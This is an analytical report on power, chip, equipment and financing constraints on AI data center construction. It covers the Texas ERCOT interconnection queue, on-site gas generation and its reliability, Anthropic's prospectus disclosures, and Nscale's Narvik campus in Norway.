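Growth so far supports Epoch's view. The record for power capacity at a single AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its findings, puts the growth in computing capacity at 2.6 times in a year. Because AI hardware becomes about 40 percent more efficient each year, that growth required only about 1.9 times as much electricity. Still, these figures can't establish how fast the industry would have grown with unlimited power. The largest projects also get scarce equipment first, so a shortage would affect them last. A buyer can pay to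 get a turbine sooner, but smaller companies then have to wait longer.

### Why queue totals mislead

News reports often measure the shortage by the gigawatts of demand waiting to connect to the Texas grid. Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* put that at about 226 GW in November 2025. In April 2026, RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* attributed the latest jump to a batch of requests from a single utility, Oncor. Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026) put the total at 438 GW by June, almost 90 percent of it for data centers. That total is about five times the grid's record demand.

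| Stage of the Texas process | Gigawatts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| All requests from large customers | 63 | End of 2024 |
| | 226 | November 2025 |
| | 438 | June 2026 |
| Submitted for the first group study | About 205 | August 2026 |
| Approved to draw power | 9.0 | March 2026 |
| Observed drawing power | 3.9 | March 2026 |

Many of these requests are speculative, and some developers file for the same project in several places. Each request counts at full size, even if the developer doesn't expect to need that much power until 2031. Under the resulting forecasts, Texas would have to more than quadruple its energy production in six years. ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026) reports that ERCOT itself calls the forecasts wrong because of the large number of requests.

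There is no reliable completion rate for data centers in Texas. The last two rows of the table come from *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live*, on the website lli-radar, which compiles ERCOT's slides and calls the result "a 0.9% funnel from request to reality". That percentage compares sites already running with a queue that nearly doubled in the seven months to June, so most requests have not had time to be completed.

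A fairer comparison uses the 2022 queue, which was about 38 GW according to the same website. Even if every site approved by March 2026 was already in that queue, less than a quarter of the 38 GW has been approved, and about a tenth is in use. The real rates are probably lower, because some approved sites must have applied later. However, ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026) measures operating sites by the most power they have ever drawn, so a site that is still adding computers counts for less than its final size.

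People sometimes apply the failure rate of proposed power plants to data centers. Developers have withdrawn 72 percent of the connection requests they have made since 2000, but that figure mainly covers generators. The 149 GW that S&P Global (2026) counts as withdrawn or terminated in Texas since 2020 was also mostly solar panels and batteries.

Screening gives a better idea of real demand. Oncor submitted only 45 GW of its 293 GW of requests for the first group study, which ERCOT calls Batch Zero. Walton (2026), in *CenterPoint says 14 GW likely eligible for Texas’ ‘Batch Zero’ large-load interconnection*, reports that CenterPoint, the Houston utility, expects about 14 GW of its requests to qualify. But the law firm Bracewell (2026) put the projects submitted statewide at about 205 GW, which is still more than twice the state's record demand.

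ERCOT was aiming to file its audit of these projects by December 10, 2026, according to Utility Dive. The study results, which should establish how much power each site may draw from the grid, are due on April 9, 2027. Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* reported in August that the audit had not yet changed the April date.

### Chips, equipment, workers and money

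A data center needs all its inputs at once, so only the scarcest one limits it. A company with enough chips to use 1,000 MW but powered buildings for only 800 MW gains nothing from more chips. In the same month, another company may have more powered buildings than it has chips to fill.

Advanced chips were scarce in 2026. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity that year and that its customers were still asking for more. In his March interview, Patel predicted an enormous shortage of memory chips, which every AI server needs in large amounts. He expects ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print the most advanced chips, to be the tightest limit by 2030. *Dylan Patel from SemiAnalysis at Dwarkesh* (Kandek, 2026) summarizes Patel's view that chip manufacturing, more than power or data centers, is the long-run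 bottleneck.

A power shortage is probably easier to work around than a shortage of chipmaking equipment. A company that can't get a large turbine can buy piston engines or fuel cells, or look for a site in another state or country, but no other company makes a substitute for ASML's most advanced lithography machines.

Waits for turbines and large transformers have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. A developer can avoid the turbine queue more easily than the transformer queue, because a grid-connected site needs transformers no matter how its power is generated. Martucci reported that skilled workers are also scarce. A lack of electricians delays both the data center and the power plant, so it can easily be mistaken for a shortage of power.

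Finance mostly limits smaller companies. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck when it introduced a panel of executives from three neoclouds, companies that have to borrow heavily. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that capital is not the primary bottleneck for leading labs. Investors committed $34.5 billion to buy more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips for Anthropic, and lent another $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW of data centers. Broadcom, a supplier of the equipment, guarantees most of the chip debt. Lenders charged 5.75 percent on the largest guaranteed part and 8.5 percent on the riskier part without a guarantee. A neocloud without such a backer would probably pay at least 8.5 percent.

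On this evidence, a lack of powered buildings delays many individual sites, but chips and memory are more likely to limit total AI computing by the end of the decade. In the next year or two, either could be the tighter limit, and nobody has published the data needed to determine which.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Stocks of uninstalled chips would be the most direct evidence of whether power is the limit. If it is, those stocks should be growing, and the chips' owners should be able to name finished buildings that are waiting for power from the utility. Companies don't publish this information. Epoch's estimate of computing capacity relies partly on chip sales, so it could include chips that haven't been installed.

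Prices would help show whether chips or power limit AI computing, if buyers and sellers disclosed them. The rent for a running chip covers both the chip and its power, so it rises when either is scarce. The resale price of an uninstalled chip should rise only if chips are scarce. If power is scarce, the premium for land with a working power connection over similar land without one should rise. Epoch AI notes that a powered site and an empty parcel are not interchangeable, but it doesn't price the difference.

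The US share of new capacity rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, which suggests that American power is not the world's tightest limit on AI computing. If it were, buyers would be sending a growing share of their chips to countries with spare electricity. Export controls explain some of the rise, but they don't cap ordinary sales to Norway or Finland. Foreign sites also take years to build, so a shift that began in 2025 might not be visible yet.

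Data center delays would be the best evidence of how far electricity limits AI computing if someone recorded their causes. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expects 50 to 60 percent of data center projects to miss the one- to two-year schedule companies hope for, but her forecast doesn't separate power from other problems. For power plants in PJM, permitting accounted for 29 percent of changes to project milestones between January 2023 and January 2026, and supply chains for 23 percent.

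A finished building without electricity does not always indicate a shortage of power. Project Jupiter's buildings stood without power in November because the state had not ruled on an air permit. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that Governor Abbott's audit held up the first 300 large projects in Texas, 90 percent of them data centers, until mid-December. A count of sites waiting for power would include all of these projects, but more turbines or transmission lines would not have opened any of them sooner.

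## Whether on-site power arrives on time and keeps running

By October 2026, developers had announced plans for about 110 GW of on-site power at US data centers, but just under 4 GW was running. They probably won't finish most of the rest this decade, and the plants they do finish will often have to run for years without grid support.

### Why the counts differ

Published totals range from 22.5 GW to 189 GW, mostly because they measure different things. Cleanview counts on-site generating capacity for US data centers at every stage from announcement to operation. Thomas, who runs the firm, found 56 GW in February 2026 and about 90 GW in June. *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026) introduced a daily tracker in October, and Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* puts the tracker's total at 110 GW.

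BloombergNEF had already counted 114 GW of planned on-site gas power worldwide by March, according to Bloomberg's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026). Almost 90 percent of the 115 projects were in the United States. Cleanview had found only 46 data centers a month earlier, so BloombergNEF probably included projects more readily.

Martos (2026), of the research group Global Energy Monitor, gives the highest figure, 189 GW. It covers US gas plants that are not yet running and will mainly serve data centers, whether or not they are behind the meter. More than half of this capacity has no named manufacturer, and nearly a quarter has no start year.

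DiChristopher and Staines (2026) report a similar number from S&P Global, 186 GW for 130 North American projects, but this is the capacity of the data centers themselves, some of which may draw much of their power from the grid. S&P expects on-site plants to serve only 22–32 GW of demand by 2030. The research firm Enverus similarly forecasts that they will serve 22.5 GW of data center demand in the United States between 2026 and 2030, about 36 percent of new data center capacity (Haubert, 2026, *Behind-the-meter generation forecast*).

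SemiAnalysis's count of equipment orders fits these forecasts worst. In September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues found 75 GW of binding equipment orders for on-site AI power, about 20 GW of which were placed in the second quarter alone. If sites install 30 to 70 percent more capacity than they need, 75 GW of generators could serve 44–58 GW of demand, roughly twice what S&P and Enverus expect. Manufacturers may deliver some of these generators after 2030, and other orders will remain after the projects they were meant for have failed. Holbrook and colleagues already see turbines from failed projects being offered for resale.

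| Stage | Latest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, without a permit | 53 GW, June 2026 | Thomas |
| Permitted, not yet under construction | 32 GW, June 2026 | Thomas |
| Equipment ordered (overlaps with the other rows) | 75 GW, September 2026 | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Under construction | About 4.4 GW, October 2026 | Thomas |
| Operating | Just under 4 GW, October 2026 | Thomas |

The last two figures are estimates based on Thomas's statement that construction had roughly quadrupled since June and operating capacity had nearly doubled. Sources differ most in what they count as "under construction." In June, Thomas counted 1.1 GW of power plants under construction, but 7.8 GW of planned generation at sites where work on the data center had started. Martos counts 16.9 GW under her wider definition.

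Thomas forecast in June that operating capacity would reach 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year, but his October figure was already higher. Some of the growth may come from better tracking, since one of the largest plants now running, at Novva's campus in West Jordan, Utah, had received almost no press coverage. Holbrook and colleagues expect about 3 GW by the end of the year, but that is IT capacity, which would normally need at least 4.7 GW of generators.

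### How researchers check a project

An air permit usually lists the make, size and number of a plant's generators, which a press release leaves out. But permits can be cheap and quick to get, so Holbrook and colleagues don't treat one as evidence that a plant will be built. One Texas developer paid $900 for a standard permit covering a 560 MW fuel-cell plant and received it in less than four weeks. At the Nexus Hubbard campus, also in Texas, the developer applied to run 5,230 MW of generators but has a contract for only enough gas to run about 750 MW.

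An order is better evidence, because manufacturers want a deposit, but some buyers order turbines without having a site, hoping to resell them at a profit.

Satellite images are the best check on construction. Fermi America's website described its Project Matador in Texas as under construction, but Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reported in June that images had shown no noticeable work for months. Fermi had no tenant, so it couldn't raise the money. Satellite images can't show whether a finished plant has a gas supply or runs reliably.

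### Promised dates and actual dates

xAI set the pace at Colossus 1. Mobile generators began arriving in June 2024, and the first chips had power by early September. None of the later projects in the table has come close to that.

| Site | When work began | When power was due | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Construction began in spring 2024; Crusoe ordered the first turbines in December 2024 | Full 1.2 GW by the third quarter of 2026 | Ten turbines (360 MW) finished in January; half the site running in April |
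| Shackelford County, Texas | Third quarter of 2025 | First building in late 2026; full site in late 2028 | About to start in September |
| Meta, New Albany, Ohio | Around mid-2025 | 400 MW by the third quarter of 2026 | Nearly complete by mid-year |
| Meta, Bowling Green, Ohio | Not known | 350 MW in mid-2027 | Due next year |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Microsoft signed in September 2025 | On-site plant in 2026 | No air permit for the planned gas engines by mid-year; Nebius switched to fuel cells |

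The completion dates for the two Texas sites come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), which used satellite images and company statements. Epoch AI notes that the late-2026 date for Shackelford County is when the developer hands over the first building, which will not yet be fully operational. Thomas found no generating equipment in images of the site from mid-2026 and thought most of the site's power was unlikely to arrive before 2027.

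Vineland is in the most trouble. Nebius is to deliver Microsoft's computing capacity in nine parts, seven of which depend on the on-site plant. Meta's New Albany plants went much better. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* found them nearly complete about a year after construction began. Williams, which is building the plants, had also finished the first phase of its own pipeline to supply them, which probably helped.

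More delays are likely. Cleanview expects 5 to 13 GW of on-site power to be running by the end of 2027, and reaching 13 GW would require every project with a signed tenant to finish on schedule. In the first half of 2026, developers pushed back the start year of about 45 GW of the gas plants that Martos tracks, which include plants for utilities.

How much time an on-site plant saves depends on when the grid connection would have arrived. The plant at xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis saved about two years at most, because xAI has since connected the site to the grid. Thomas says Colossus would have opened in 2031 if xAI had built it in Virginia, where a connection can take seven years. Vantage's data center in Sterling, Virginia, is a better example of a long wait. The local utility told Vantage that a connection was many years away, so the company trucked in eight gas turbines and has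 run the site on them since September 2025.

*A Phased Development Framework Enabling Islanded Operation of Sustainable AI Data Centers* (Ghosh, Mohammed and Sadi, 2026) allows a new site about 24 months to start operating without the grid and 48 to 60 months to connect to it. On that schedule, on-site power saves two to three years. A plant that is a year late still saves one to two years, which is worth $2.9–5.8 billion per GW even to a company that can delay buying its chips.

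The grid connection may also be late, and SemiAnalysis reports that utilities often pay no penalty for the delay, even when the developer has made a billion-dollar commitment.

### Money, gas, equipment and people

Developers need four things besides air permits, and missing any one of them can stop a plant. Like Fermi, developers commonly lack a tenant, even when they have already found equipment. The 4.5 GW Homer City project in Pennsylvania, for example, expected its first turbines in June 2026 but had not announced a main tenant.

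Gas is plentiful in the United States, but even a developer with a pipeline near the site needs firm transportation, a contract that reserves pipeline space for a set quantity of gas each day. Interruptible service is cheaper, but the pipeline company can cut deliveries when the pipe is full, which tends to happen in cold weather.

Pipelines are easier to build in Texas because a line that stays within the state generally needs only state approval. Crusoe filed to build its own pipeline at Abilene. But the owner of a purely private line can't force landowners to sell access, so if one refuses, the line has to be rerouted. Elsewhere, even a short pipeline can take longer than the power plant. The 13-mile line to the Entergy plants that will power Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana should take 19 months from the federal application to the first gas.

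Project Jupiter's pipeline was due by contract on August 15, 2026, but it still had no approved route on that date. Its owner now gives a due date of February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May, but not enough for the full 2.45 GW until mid-2028.

Generators have become easier to find, at least for buyers who will accept piston engines. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders from off-grid data centers, up from 12 a year earlier. Projects increasingly wait for transformers and switchgear, the equipment that routes power around the site and disconnects faults. The data center needs much of the same equipment for its own electrical system. Ghosh and colleagues suggest using open-air circuit breakers because enclosed ones take longer to arrive.

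Labor is also scarce. Holbrook and colleagues expect the data center buildout to be 288,000 workers short in 2027. A combined-cycle plant needs boilermakers, and the country has only 10,200. Piston engines don't need boilermakers but do need electricians, so the power plant competes for electricians with its own data center. Factory-built sections can cut electricians' hours on site by about 85 percent.

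Caterpillar's engines need a partial overhaul after about 20,000 hours, or every two and a half years if they run 8,000 hours a year. The Monarch campus in West Virginia has ordered 2 GW of these engines, which is about 1,000 engines at roughly 2 MW each. At that rate of use, they would need about 400 partial overhauls a year.

Many developers have never run a power plant. Latitude Media reports that power companies and engineering contractors are getting more calls from developers who have damaged their turbines and have nobody to fix them. Sheldon Kimber, whose company Intersect builds power projects for Google, told Latitude Media it was "absolutely absurd" how many inexperienced teams were entering the business.

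### What the grid normally does

An islanded plant has no grid to steady its power, so it has to absorb every sudden change in demand itself. AI computing makes these changes unusually large and fast because thousands of chips start and pause work together.

Swings in demand can damage a turbine even if it has plenty of capacity. The shaft between the turbine and its generator twists slightly under load and, like a spring, tends to twist back and forth at certain frequencies. If demand rises and falls at close to one of those frequencies, each swing adds to the twist. Haggi and Morankar (2026), in *Resilient Design and Optimal Operation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, warn that this can fatigue the metal, damage equipment and cause generators to trip, or disconnect automatically to protect themselves.

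A sudden loss of generation causes a different problem. The US grid runs at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). If a generator fails, the others slow down as they take on its load, and the frequency falls. Their inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to keep turning, limits how fast this happens:

rate of fall = (60 Hz × power lost) ÷ (2 × H × capacity still running)

The inertia constant, H, is the number of seconds for which the energy in the spinning machines could supply their full output. If H is three seconds and a site loses a 100 MW generator but still has 1,200 MW running, the frequency falls by 0.83 Hz a second and drops below 59 Hz in 1.2 seconds. On a grid with 60,000 MW running and the same H, the frequency would fall one-fiftieth as fast after the same failure. Caterpillar's engines are fast for gas generators, but Thomas reports that they take about seven seconds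 to go from no load to full load. Batteries can respond in milliseconds.

Short circuits are harder for batteries to handle. Circuit breakers trip in response to the surge of current that a short circuit causes. Engines and turbines can supply five to ten times their normal current during a fault, while the electronics that connect batteries, solar panels and fuel cells limit them to 1.2 to 2 times. Holbrook and colleagues warn that a site supplied only through such electronics may be unable to clear its own short circuits.

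Most designs therefore combine several kinds of equipment. Haggi and Morankar place some batteries next to the computers, to smooth demand before it reaches the turbines, and others next to the generators, to take over if a generator fails. Flywheels, which store energy in a spinning mass, can absorb quick swings. Synchronous condensers, which are spinning machines that burn no fuel, add inertia and fault current. In simulations, Ghosh and colleagues found that gas generators and "grid-forming" batteries could together reliably supply a data center. Grid-forming batteries set the site's voltage and frequency instead of following another machine's.

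Fuel cells have no heavy spinning parts and change their output slowly, so they rely on supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but can release it almost instantly. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that Bloom needs about 2 MW of supercapacitors for every 3 MW of fuel cells. For Project Jupiter that would be about 1.6 GW, compared with 58 MW in the precedent they cite.

Smoothing power demand also helps limit pollution. Modern turbines burn cleanly only above about half their rated output, so a sudden drop in computing can raise their emissions.

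### What has broken so far

Latitude Media collected the main failures reported in 2026. Bloomberg reported in August that gas turbines had cracked at small projects in Britain and at xAI's Colossus campus in Memphis. The Information reported problems with backup gas turbines and cooling equipment at Abilene. The television station WUSA9 reported a "critical power failure" that summer at the gas plant of Vantage's Virginia data center. The data center had to run on diesel generators for nearly 24 hours, and neighbors complained about the noise and fumes.

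If that was the Vantage plant's only failure in a year, it was available 99.7 percent of the time. Holbrook and colleagues put the average for the US grid at 99.93 percent, or about six hours of outages a year. The computers may have had power throughout, but only because Vantage had a second set of generators.

Crusoe has published one of the few operating records for on-site power. It covers a small site in Sparks, Nevada, that runs on solar panels and used car batteries, with the grid as backup. The site was available 99.2 percent of the time over seven months, or about 40 hours of downtime. Operators of large gas plants generally don't publish such figures. These cases show that the engineering problems are real, but we can't tell from them how often such plants fail.

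### How many spare generators are enough

Suppose a site needs ten 100 MW generators, each of which works 95 percent of the time, and that they fail independently. With exactly ten, all of them work at once only 60 percent of the time. With twelve, the site has enough power as long as no more than two are out:

- None out: 0.95¹² = 0.540
- One out: 12 × 0.05 × 0.95¹¹ = 0.341
- Two out: 66 × 0.05² × 0.95¹⁰ = 0.099

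The total is 0.980, so the site is short of power 2 percent of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of generators.

| Generators installed | Time with at least ten working | Time short of power, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9% | 3,500 hours |
| 11 | 89.8% | 890 hours |
| 12 | 98.0% | 171 hours |
| 13 | 99.7% | 27 hours |
| 14 | 99.96% | 4 hours |
| 16 | 99.9994% | 3 minutes |

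Fourteen generators would make the site's power slightly more reliable than the average grid, and sixteen would meet the "five nines" standard. The site needs ten, so these are 40 and 60 percent more than it needs, within the IEA's range of 30 to 70 percent. With fourteen installed, the site would be only one generator short during more than nine-tenths of its shortage time, and could then keep 90 percent of its computers running.

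If the site instead used 115 generators of 10 MW each, only 15 percent more capacity than it needs, it would have enough power 99.98 percent of the time. This supports Haubert's claim that engines and fuel cells need less extra capacity than large turbines. But with 10 percent extra, his lowest figure, this site would be short of power about 2 percent of the time.

The results depend on the assumption that each generator is available 95 percent of the time. At 90 percent, a site with fourteen large generators would be short of power for 81 hours a year instead of four. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that gas plants typically spend a third or more of the year out of service. At that rate, fourteen generators would meet the site's demand less than half the time. That rate is probably too pessimistic for new machines with a good maintenance crew, but many developers don't have such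 a crew.

The calculation also assumes that generators fail independently, which is wrong for a real plant. They may all depend on the same gas pipeline and control system, and if they are the same model, they may share a defect. A violent swing in demand can also trip many of them at once. If the site with fourteen generators also lost all of them for 24 hours a year, about as long as the Virginia outage, it would be short of power for about 28 hours a year. More generators of the same kind would hardly help. The site would need a second gas supply, fuel stored on site or a connection to the grid.

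### Gas prices and Anthropic's disclosures

Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, for a planned public share sale, describes these risks from the tenant's side. Its section on "Electrical Power and Fuel Constraints" discloses that some of Anthropic's planned data centers will run on their own gas plants, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *AI Giant Anthropic Tells Wall Street It Needs Gas—and Pipelines* (2026). An amended filing on November 2 says that fuel costs and related charges at those sites pass through to Anthropic, and warns of possible pipeline bottlenecks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026).

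The price of gas is the smaller of these two risks. At the heat rate used earlier, a rise of $1 per million Btu adds $8.60 to the cost of a megawatt-hour, or $72 million a year for a site with 1 GW of IT capacity. The site would lose that much rent in a little over two days without gas. But prices could rise by more than $1. Latitude Media expects AI companies' own demand to push prices up at a time when the war with Iran has already increased demand for American gas exports.

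Anthropic also shortened its wait for equipment by taking over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators from OnePWR for about $3.4 billion, the Financial Times reported. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, calls this the largest purchase of generating equipment by an AI company. OnePWR's financial adviser has confirmed a sale at that price to an AI lab but hasn't named the lab. The price is about $2,000 per kilowatt, the top of the range that Pandey and colleagues gave in late 2025 for turbines including installation.

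### What happens when the grid arrives

Most owners plan to connect to the grid eventually and keep at least some of their generators as backup. An owner could also keep the plant running and sell power to the grid, which requires separate approval from the grid operator.

Some projects that developers call off-grid are designed to connect to the grid later. Thomas (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Amazon plans up to 7.65 GW of gas turbines for a campus in Pecos County, Texas. A spokesperson said the site was "designed to transition to grid-connected service as interconnection timelines allow". Meta's Bowling Green plant is due to start without a grid connection, but it is a few hundred feet from a large substation, and Meta has told local officials that it will pay for new grid equipment.

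Contracts for on-site power may last much longer than the wait for a grid connection. Meta's agreement for Bowling Green runs for ten years. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) found that some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases. If a company gets its grid connection after five years, it could spend the remaining five or fifteen years of its contract paying for a plant it rarely uses.

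On the earlier assumptions, a $5 billion plant costs $657 million a year in capital charges, whether it runs or not. That equals about 21 days' rent on the computers, before subtracting any savings from not buying diesel generators for backup. In PJM, the owner could recover some of the charge by selling the plant's capacity. PJM would count 78 percent of the capacity of 1,560 MW of gas generators. At the auction price of $325 per MW-day, that would earn about $144 million a year, a little over a fifth of the charge.

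## Norway: spare hydropower and a change of tenant

Around Narvik, inside the Arctic Circle, hydropower plants can produce more electricity than the region can use or export. A data center there can run on existing plants instead of waiting for turbines and a gas pipeline. OpenAI picked the area in July 2025 for its first European data center, but Microsoft has since taken the capacity. In November 2026 the Norwegian government concluded that Norway didn't have enough power for everyone else who wants to build data centers there.

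### Why power is cheap in the north

Nscale (2025) attributed Narvik's low prices to abundant hydropower, low local demand and limited transmission capacity. The limited transmission keeps the area's surplus power from benefiting the rest of the country.

Norway divides its wholesale electricity market into five price zones. Power flows from cheaper zones to more expensive ones until their prices match or the lines between them are full. Suppose northern plants can generate 1,000 MW more than the region needs, but the lines out can carry only 600 MW. The other 400 MW has no buyer, and a plant with a full reservoir has to sell cheaply or let water spill. Northern Sweden, which is also connected to the region, usually has its own surplus.

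In 2024 the wholesale price in the northern zone averaged around €25 per MWh, about half the price in the southwest, where undersea cables connect the market to Germany and Britain. The gap widened in 2025.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* gives the campus's electricity cost as 4 to 5 cents per kWh, against up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe. (This is higher than the wholesale price, so it probably includes grid charges.) For a site with 100 MW of IT capacity and a PUE of 1.1, a saving of 5 cents per kWh comes to:

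110 MW × 8,760 hours × $50 = $48 million a year

At the price Microsoft pays Nebius, that equals about 15 days' rent. As in the Gulf, the low price matters less than getting the power at all. Microsoft seems to agree. It has not pulled out of Narvik, but in October 2026 it pulled out as the main customer of Nscale's first British data center, which was running very late for lack of power (Seglsten, 2026, *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt*).

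### From OpenAI to Microsoft

Nscale, Aker and OpenAI announced Stargate Norway on July 31, 2025. They planned a campus at Kvandal, outside Narvik, with 230 MW of capacity and 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, and hoped to add another 290 MW later. Nscale and Aker had committed about $1 billion, but only to a first phase of 20 MW. OpenAI had no contract, and the announcement said only that the company "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", or buyer.

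Microsoft signed a contract that September, worth $6.2 billion over five years according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At the usual rent of $10–12 million per MW per year, this would pay for 103–124 MW, or about half the campus.

In March 2026 the two owners folded their joint venture into Nscale, and Aker became Nscale's largest shareholder. A month later, Nscale (2026) announced that Microsoft would rent more than 30,000 additional chips at Narvik in 2027, from Nvidia's new Rubin generation. OpenAI had negotiated for capacity at the site but never reached an agreement, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026).

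It is unclear why the talks failed. OpenAI had just paused a similar plan with Nscale in Britain, blaming energy prices and regulation. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reports that OpenAI wouldn't say whether the same concerns applied in Norway. Energy prices are an unlikely reason, because power in Narvik is cheap. OpenAI told ITPro that it was going ahead in Norway and would get computing capacity there through Microsoft. The chips may therefore still run OpenAI's models, with Microsoft bearing the risk of the long contract.

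In May, banks and Eksfin, Norway's state export credit agency, committed $790 million to the campus. Nscale (2026) said the lenders might provide the same amount again for a further 115 MW, half of the planned 230 MW, but had not committed to it. That half may therefore not have had firm financing yet.

No computers were running on July 5, 2026, the date of Epoch's latest satellite image. Epoch expected two buildings with 92 MW of IT capacity to be operating by the end of the year. They would provide as much computing power as 265,000 H100s, slightly more than the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, presumably because Microsoft is renting newer chips.

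The campus will almost certainly miss its original target, since companies working on the site give later dates. Vattenfall, the Swedish state power company, has a PPA to supply much of the first phase's electricity from 2027 to 2031 and expects operations to begin in 2027. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports that the builder, Hent, has contracts for three buildings totaling 100 MW and should also finish in 2027.

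Even the 2027 dates may slip, judging by Nscale's smaller site at Glomfjord, farther south. *Spår børskrasj for KI-sentre som bygges på gigantgjeld* (Osgjerd and Strøm, 2026) reports that the company admits construction there is four months behind schedule. Nscale has brought in a floating hotel with 200 rooms to house workers from many countries. ServerNews' *Сдача ЦОД Nscale в норвежском Глом-фьорде отложена на полгода* (2026), a Russian report on findings by the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, puts the delay closer to six months. It also reports a transformer fire, leaks in the cooling system, and only 6.4 MW of the planned 30 MW in service in October.

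### Whether permits are lighter

Supporters of foreign sites often promise lighter permitting. Permitting has not delayed construction at Kvandal much, but this is partly because Nscale started building without one of the approvals.

The first building started going up in August 2025. The Norwegian energy regulator, NVE (2025), licensed the site's transformers, substations and underground cables that December. Norwegian law requires anyone building a data center larger than 2 MW to study how to use its waste heat, and to get the study approved before construction starts. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *NVE gir Nscale varsel om tvangsmulkt* (2026), NVE found that Nscale had not submitted a study and called this a serious breach of the Energy Act. NVE had warned Nscale that summer. In September it set a deadline of November 15 and threatened a fine, but did not order work to stop.

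In 2025, OpenAI promoted the project partly on its waste heat, which it said low-carbon businesses in the region would be able to use. Under a more recent plan, Nscale would pump cold seawater from near the small-boat harbor at Bjerkvik and return it to the sea warm. Local politicians agreed in June 2026 to let the company study this, according to Digi.no's *Ja til sjøvannskjøling av datasenter i Bjerkvik*. Nscale must document the effect on marine life, and it must replace a wood that residents use for play and recreation if the work damages it. These conditions are ordinary, and Nscale learned of them early enough to change the design.

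Kvandal is also taking longer than the announcements suggest. Epoch's images show that land clearing had begun by July 2023, two years before OpenAI announced the project. If the first computers start in 2027, the site will have taken at least three and a half years, compared with the planned two years or so for Abilene. OpenAI could set a target date only 17 months away because someone else had already prepared the land.

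The project is good evidence that northern Norway can supply 230 MW to one campus. It is of little use for estimating how quickly a company could open a campus on an undeveloped site. It also can't establish that the region has enough power for a second campus, and Nscale's own plans suggest it may not.

| Nscale site | Capacity | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Glomfjord | 30 MW | 6.4 MW running in October |
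| Kvandal, near Narvik | 230 MW | Grid capacity allocated; under construction |
| Ballangsleira, Narvik municipality | 140 MW | Waiting in the grid queue |
| Hemnes, Helgeland | Up to 1,000 MW | Waiting in the grid queue |

If all four sites ran constantly at full capacity, they would use 12.3 TWh a year, about 8 percent of the electricity Norway generates in a normal year. Even Kvandal may have little room to grow. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that Kvandal's allocation could rise by 60 MW, from 230 to 290 MW, whereas the 2025 plan included an ambition to add 290 MW.

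### A full queue and a change of policy

Norwegian grid companies have a general duty to connect customers. They reserve capacity for projects that are far enough along, broadly in the order they apply, and the rest wait. Valle (2026) reports in *Nscale vil bygge gigawatt-datasenter i Helgeland* that Nscale could get its gigawatt at Hemnes only if other customers dropped out of a queue that is already full.

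Many projects in the power queue will probably drop out. Reynir Jóhannesson, head of Norway's data center industry association, points out that joining the queue is free, and the industry says much of it is "air". *Datasenterindustrien om strømkøen* (Valle, 2026) also cites a report estimating that capacity already reserved for data centers could cover most of the industry's growth. That may be true nationally, but it is little help to a newcomer if other companies hold the reservations.

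Norway's government resisted calls to choose between power customers in the summer of 2026. In June, Denmark proposed sending data centers to the back of its power queue. Norway's energy minister, Terje Aasland, rejected the idea that politicians should decide which industries get power first, according to *Danmark vil sende datasentre bakerst i strømkøen* (Solberg, 2026). In August, the digitalization minister turned down a special licensing scheme, which she said would add bureaucracy and weaken investment. By then, Denmark, the Netherlands, Ireland and Finland had stricter requirements for data centers than Norway, according to *Danmark, Nederland, Irland og Finland stiller strengere krav til datasentre enn Norge* (Teknisk Ukeblad, 2026).

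On November 9, Aasland and a new digitalization minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced a different policy. The government now wants "controlled growth" and aims to license data centers, according to *Regjeringen vil ha en kontrollert vekst av samfunnsnyttige datasentre i Norge* (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet, 2026). Meanwhile, the national grid operator, Statnett, has suspended new capacity reservations for data centers until further notice (Breivik, *Nå må vi ta grep om datasentrene*, 2026).

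The pause makes Kvandal more valuable, because Nscale already has its 230 MW there and new competitors can't get power. It hurts Nscale's site at Hemnes. It also weakens the argument that a willing government offers more certainty than an American utility. A developer that started planning in August, when the minister ruled out licenses, faced different rules by November.

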